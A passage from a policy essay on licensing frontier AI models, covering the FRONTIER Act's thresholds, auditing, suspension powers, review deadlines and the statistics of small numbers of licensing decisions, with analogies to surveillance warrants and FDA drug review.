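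Legislators can spare small companies by setting a high threshold. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a high threshold may make regulatory capture more likely, because the agency would deal with only about five companies. The agency would probably also have to hire their former staff, as the Institute for Security and Technology warns, and OpenAI's proposal would have it design tests with the companies.

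Kapoor and Narayanan also thought governments could not enforce licences for long. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Once many people can afford to train a dangerous model, no agency can police them all, so licensing would delay the spread of such models by a few years at most. That delay could still be valuable if companies used it to repair vulnerable software. As training becomes more efficient, however, the FRONTIER Act would miss dangerous models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic suggests that adding a threshold based on capabilities may make sense.

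### Models change after approval

A wiretap order covers particular lines for a fixed period, but a developer can give a model new tools or weaker safeguards the week after its release. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report for a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Officials would write the criteria, but the developer would be the first to decide whether a change met them.

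In this respect an AI licence resembles the FISC's yearly approval of Section 702 more than a warrant for one suspect. The court approved rules and later learned that software or staff had not followed them. A reviewer who approves a model also needs to follow up, so the licence needs an expiry date and a duty to report changes and failures. Follow-up can do little once a developer has published a model's weights, because no order can retrieve every copy.

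### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that releasing a model would cause a disaster costing *H*. If the model is harmless, blocking it costs society *C* in lost benefits. Blocking is then the better choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the disaster would do 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary block, the reviewer should block the release when *p* exceeds 1%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. Probable cause applies much the same threshold to every suspect, which would make little sense for models that differ so much in the harm they could do. The FRONTIER Act's standard is closer to European proportionality. Under it, the reviewer considers whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of both the probability and the size of the harm.

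Reviewers can easily misjudge both *H* and *C*. *H* should include only the harm that people could not already do with other available tools, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5. *C* includes lost protection as well as lost sales, since organisations were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems when the government's order cut them off. *C* is usually much smaller for a month's delay than for a permanent ban, so a reviewer can reasonably demand more tests even when the evidence would not justify a refusal.

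Some researchers would gather more evidence before giving anyone a veto. Ho and his co-authors (2024) examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned against rushing into heavy regulation. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* prefers incident reports and third-party audits under government oversight, which would give officials more information without requiring a much larger agency. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends a similar approach in California's frontier AI law, under which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The physicist Steven Koonin is more sceptical of regulating development at all. He argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can regulate uses of AI but that traditional regulation is less able to control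 the global race to build more capable models.

The surveillance record partly supports the case for checking after the fact, because auditors and inspectors found many errors that judges had missed. But an incident report comes too late for the victims of a disaster, and disclosure doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that its evaluator has warned against. Because MI5 needed its warrants renewed, the British judges could also press for repairs in a way that an inspector without a veto could not have.

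### Choosing the reviewer's powers

**Independent access.** Outsiders who can only send requests to a finished model may miss what the developer's staff have discovered. They also need internal test results, staff warnings and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that even the best current outside assessments make too little use of non-public information. The main objection is security, since every additional person with access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict copying and require auditors to work on site. These limits seem reasonable in exchange for full access, provided that auditors can keep enough notes to support their conclusions.

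A licensing body could **appoint an opponent** to argue against release, since the developer will argue for it. The nearest equivalent in the main American proposals is the independent evaluator in Anthropic's, who would give an opinion rather than argue for refusal. An opponent would add cost and delay, though not much if there were only 20 applications a year. The greater danger is that the opponent would see only the developer's submission, just as the Public Interest Monitor saw only the applicant's in the case of Victoria's prison microphones. An opponent should therefore be able to demand documents and commission tests. Legislators could also let the opponent appeal an approval, which would make appeals less one-sided.

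A reviewer who can only approve or refuse may approve a doubtful release to avoid blocking a useful product. Letting the reviewer attach conditions allows a compromise, such as a limited launch. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to new models. But conditions can also accumulate without making anyone safer, and officials could use them to extract unrelated concessions. Officials should therefore state which risk each condition addresses and what would have to happen for the condition to be lifted. The FRONTIER Act already requires something similar when the government suspends a model.

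Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government's testers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this would weaken review most when the testers were busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

The FDA once had a similar problem because the 1938 drug law gave it only 60 days to stop a new drug, as *Certified Safe* recounts. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the clock. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Because the company withdrew the application, a count of refusals would not include one of the FDA's most famous decisions. That year Congress gave the agency more time and required its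 explicit approval.

A default of refusal has the opposite fault, because an understaffed agency can keep a product off the market without deciding that it is dangerous. Allowing the agency one extension, with a published explanation, and then requiring a decision signed by a named official would limit both problems.

A licensing body with few cases has time to write reasons for its decisions, and it should do so for approvals as well as refusals, as Canada's Intelligence Commissioner does. Written reasons show the next developer what it has to do to pass, and they let a court check whether officials treated similar models alike. Without them, nobody can tell whether an approval rested on strong evidence or resulted from a missed deadline. However, reasons may reveal weaknesses, and they can become a formality, as they did in German wiretap orders.

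The FBI audits suggest that auditors should compare what a developer told the reviewer with the developer's internal records, including records it did not mention. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would mainly check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Such an audit can find full compliance even if the company left a worrying test result out of its report. The bill does impose a limited duty of candour by prohibiting developers from knowingly giving a false impression in some public reports, but enforcing that duty requires someone to look for violations.

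It matters who examines the applicant. Internal auditors, the subject of *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), may get access to sensitive information more easily, but they work for the applicant. The developer usually pays outside auditors, and Sexton warns that this could make them rubber stamps. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by barring payment that depends on the compliance audit's result. The organisations that assess the largest developers' safety could lose their licences if a model they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. Utah's judges face no comparable penalty for approving a bad warrant. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes government examiners instead, which is practical when there are only a few companies to examine.

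Since tests will miss some dangers, a reviewer needs the power to suspend a model after release. But customers can then suddenly lose a product they rely on, and officials can use the power to punish a company they dislike. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

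The power to suspend a model should not replace a decision before release, because officials may be reluctant to withdraw a model that millions of people already use. As Sexton points out, the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. The White House and leading developers have since chosen an even lighter approach, the voluntary Joint Commitment they published in October. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

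### What twenty decisions can show

Suppose a licensing body decides 20 applications in its first year and refuses none. If its true refusal rate is *r* and its decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − *r*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest refusal rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

A licensing body that received 20 applications in a year and refused none could have a true refusal rate anywhere from zero to about one in seven. It would have a 40% chance of a year without refusals if it refused as often as the Dutch committee did in 2025, and a 96% chance if it refused as rarely as the British judges. After five years and 100 applications without a refusal, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. It would need about 1,650 applications without a refusal, or more than 80 years at the same pace,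 to show that its rate was below Britain's one in 550.

These calculations are optimistic because the decisions would not be independent. Several applications might come from one developer or involve closely related models. As the selection model implies, even a precise refusal rate would not show how many weak applications developers had held back.

Changes are more informative because they are more common. If the body changed or refused applications as often as the FISC did in 2025, the chance of a year without any changes or refusals would be about one in 20,000. But a year's applications would still give only a rough estimate of how often the body makes changes. If it changed eight of the 20, the 95% range for its true rate would run from 19% to 64%.

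Audits provide more data from the same few cases. The FBI's applications contained nearly 190 factual claims each, so 20 files of that size would give auditors about 3,800 claims to check. The licensing body could also test its evaluators on models in which another team had hidden known flaws. If they found only three of ten flaws, even a perfect approval record would not be reassuring.

### What the licensing body should publish

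| Record | What it would reveal | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| First draft and final version of each application, with who asked for each change | Whether review limited the release or only improved the paperwork | How a safeguard works |
| Conditions, with start and end dates | How the body restricted releases, and for how long | Names of customers with early access |
| Refusals and withdrawals, with reasons | Applications that failed, including those without a formal refusal | The model's name, for a fixed period |
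| Review hours, separating testing, reading and waiting | How much work went into each decision | Names of staff |
| Missed deadlines and emergency releases | How often models went out without a full review | Little or nothing |
| Audit errors, including omissions, by seriousness and number of files checked | Whether reviewers had accurate and complete information | Details that would expose an unrepaired flaw |
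| Problems found after release, and whether anyone had tested for them | What the review missed | Instructions for an attack |
| Suspensions, with reasons and duration | Whether the body acted on new evidence | Intelligence sources |

The licensing body should record this information as it works, because developers and officials may later disagree about who caused a change. It should log staff hours automatically where possible. It should also start counting drafts when a developer first shows it a model, to avoid the gap in the Justice Department's figures.

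The licensing body can publish what kind of change a developer made without the technical detail. For example, it could say that a developer strengthened its protection against cyberattacks after testers defeated the first version, without saying how they defeated it. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, the body can release more. Information about a withdrawn model may help competitors, so the body could wait six months or a year before naming the model, but it should include the withdrawal in that year's total.

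Grouping the figures, as American officials do with the number of surveillance targets, would not work well for AI licensing. With five developers and 20 applications, readers could often guess which company a figure described, and broad ranges would hide nearly everything of interest. Publishing each case after a delay would protect developers better and give the public more information.

Someone outside the licensing body also needs to see the complete record, or officials could use secrecy to hide their mistakes. An inspector general and the relevant congressional committees could review it. The FRONTIER Act would make developers describe and justify each redaction in their public reports and send the government a full copy. The act is inconsistent about audits, however, because another clause gives officials only the redacted audit report. Anthropic proposes a test for risk reports like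 its own that a licensing body could also apply to its decisions. Someone who reads the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the overall risk similar to that of someone who has seen everything.
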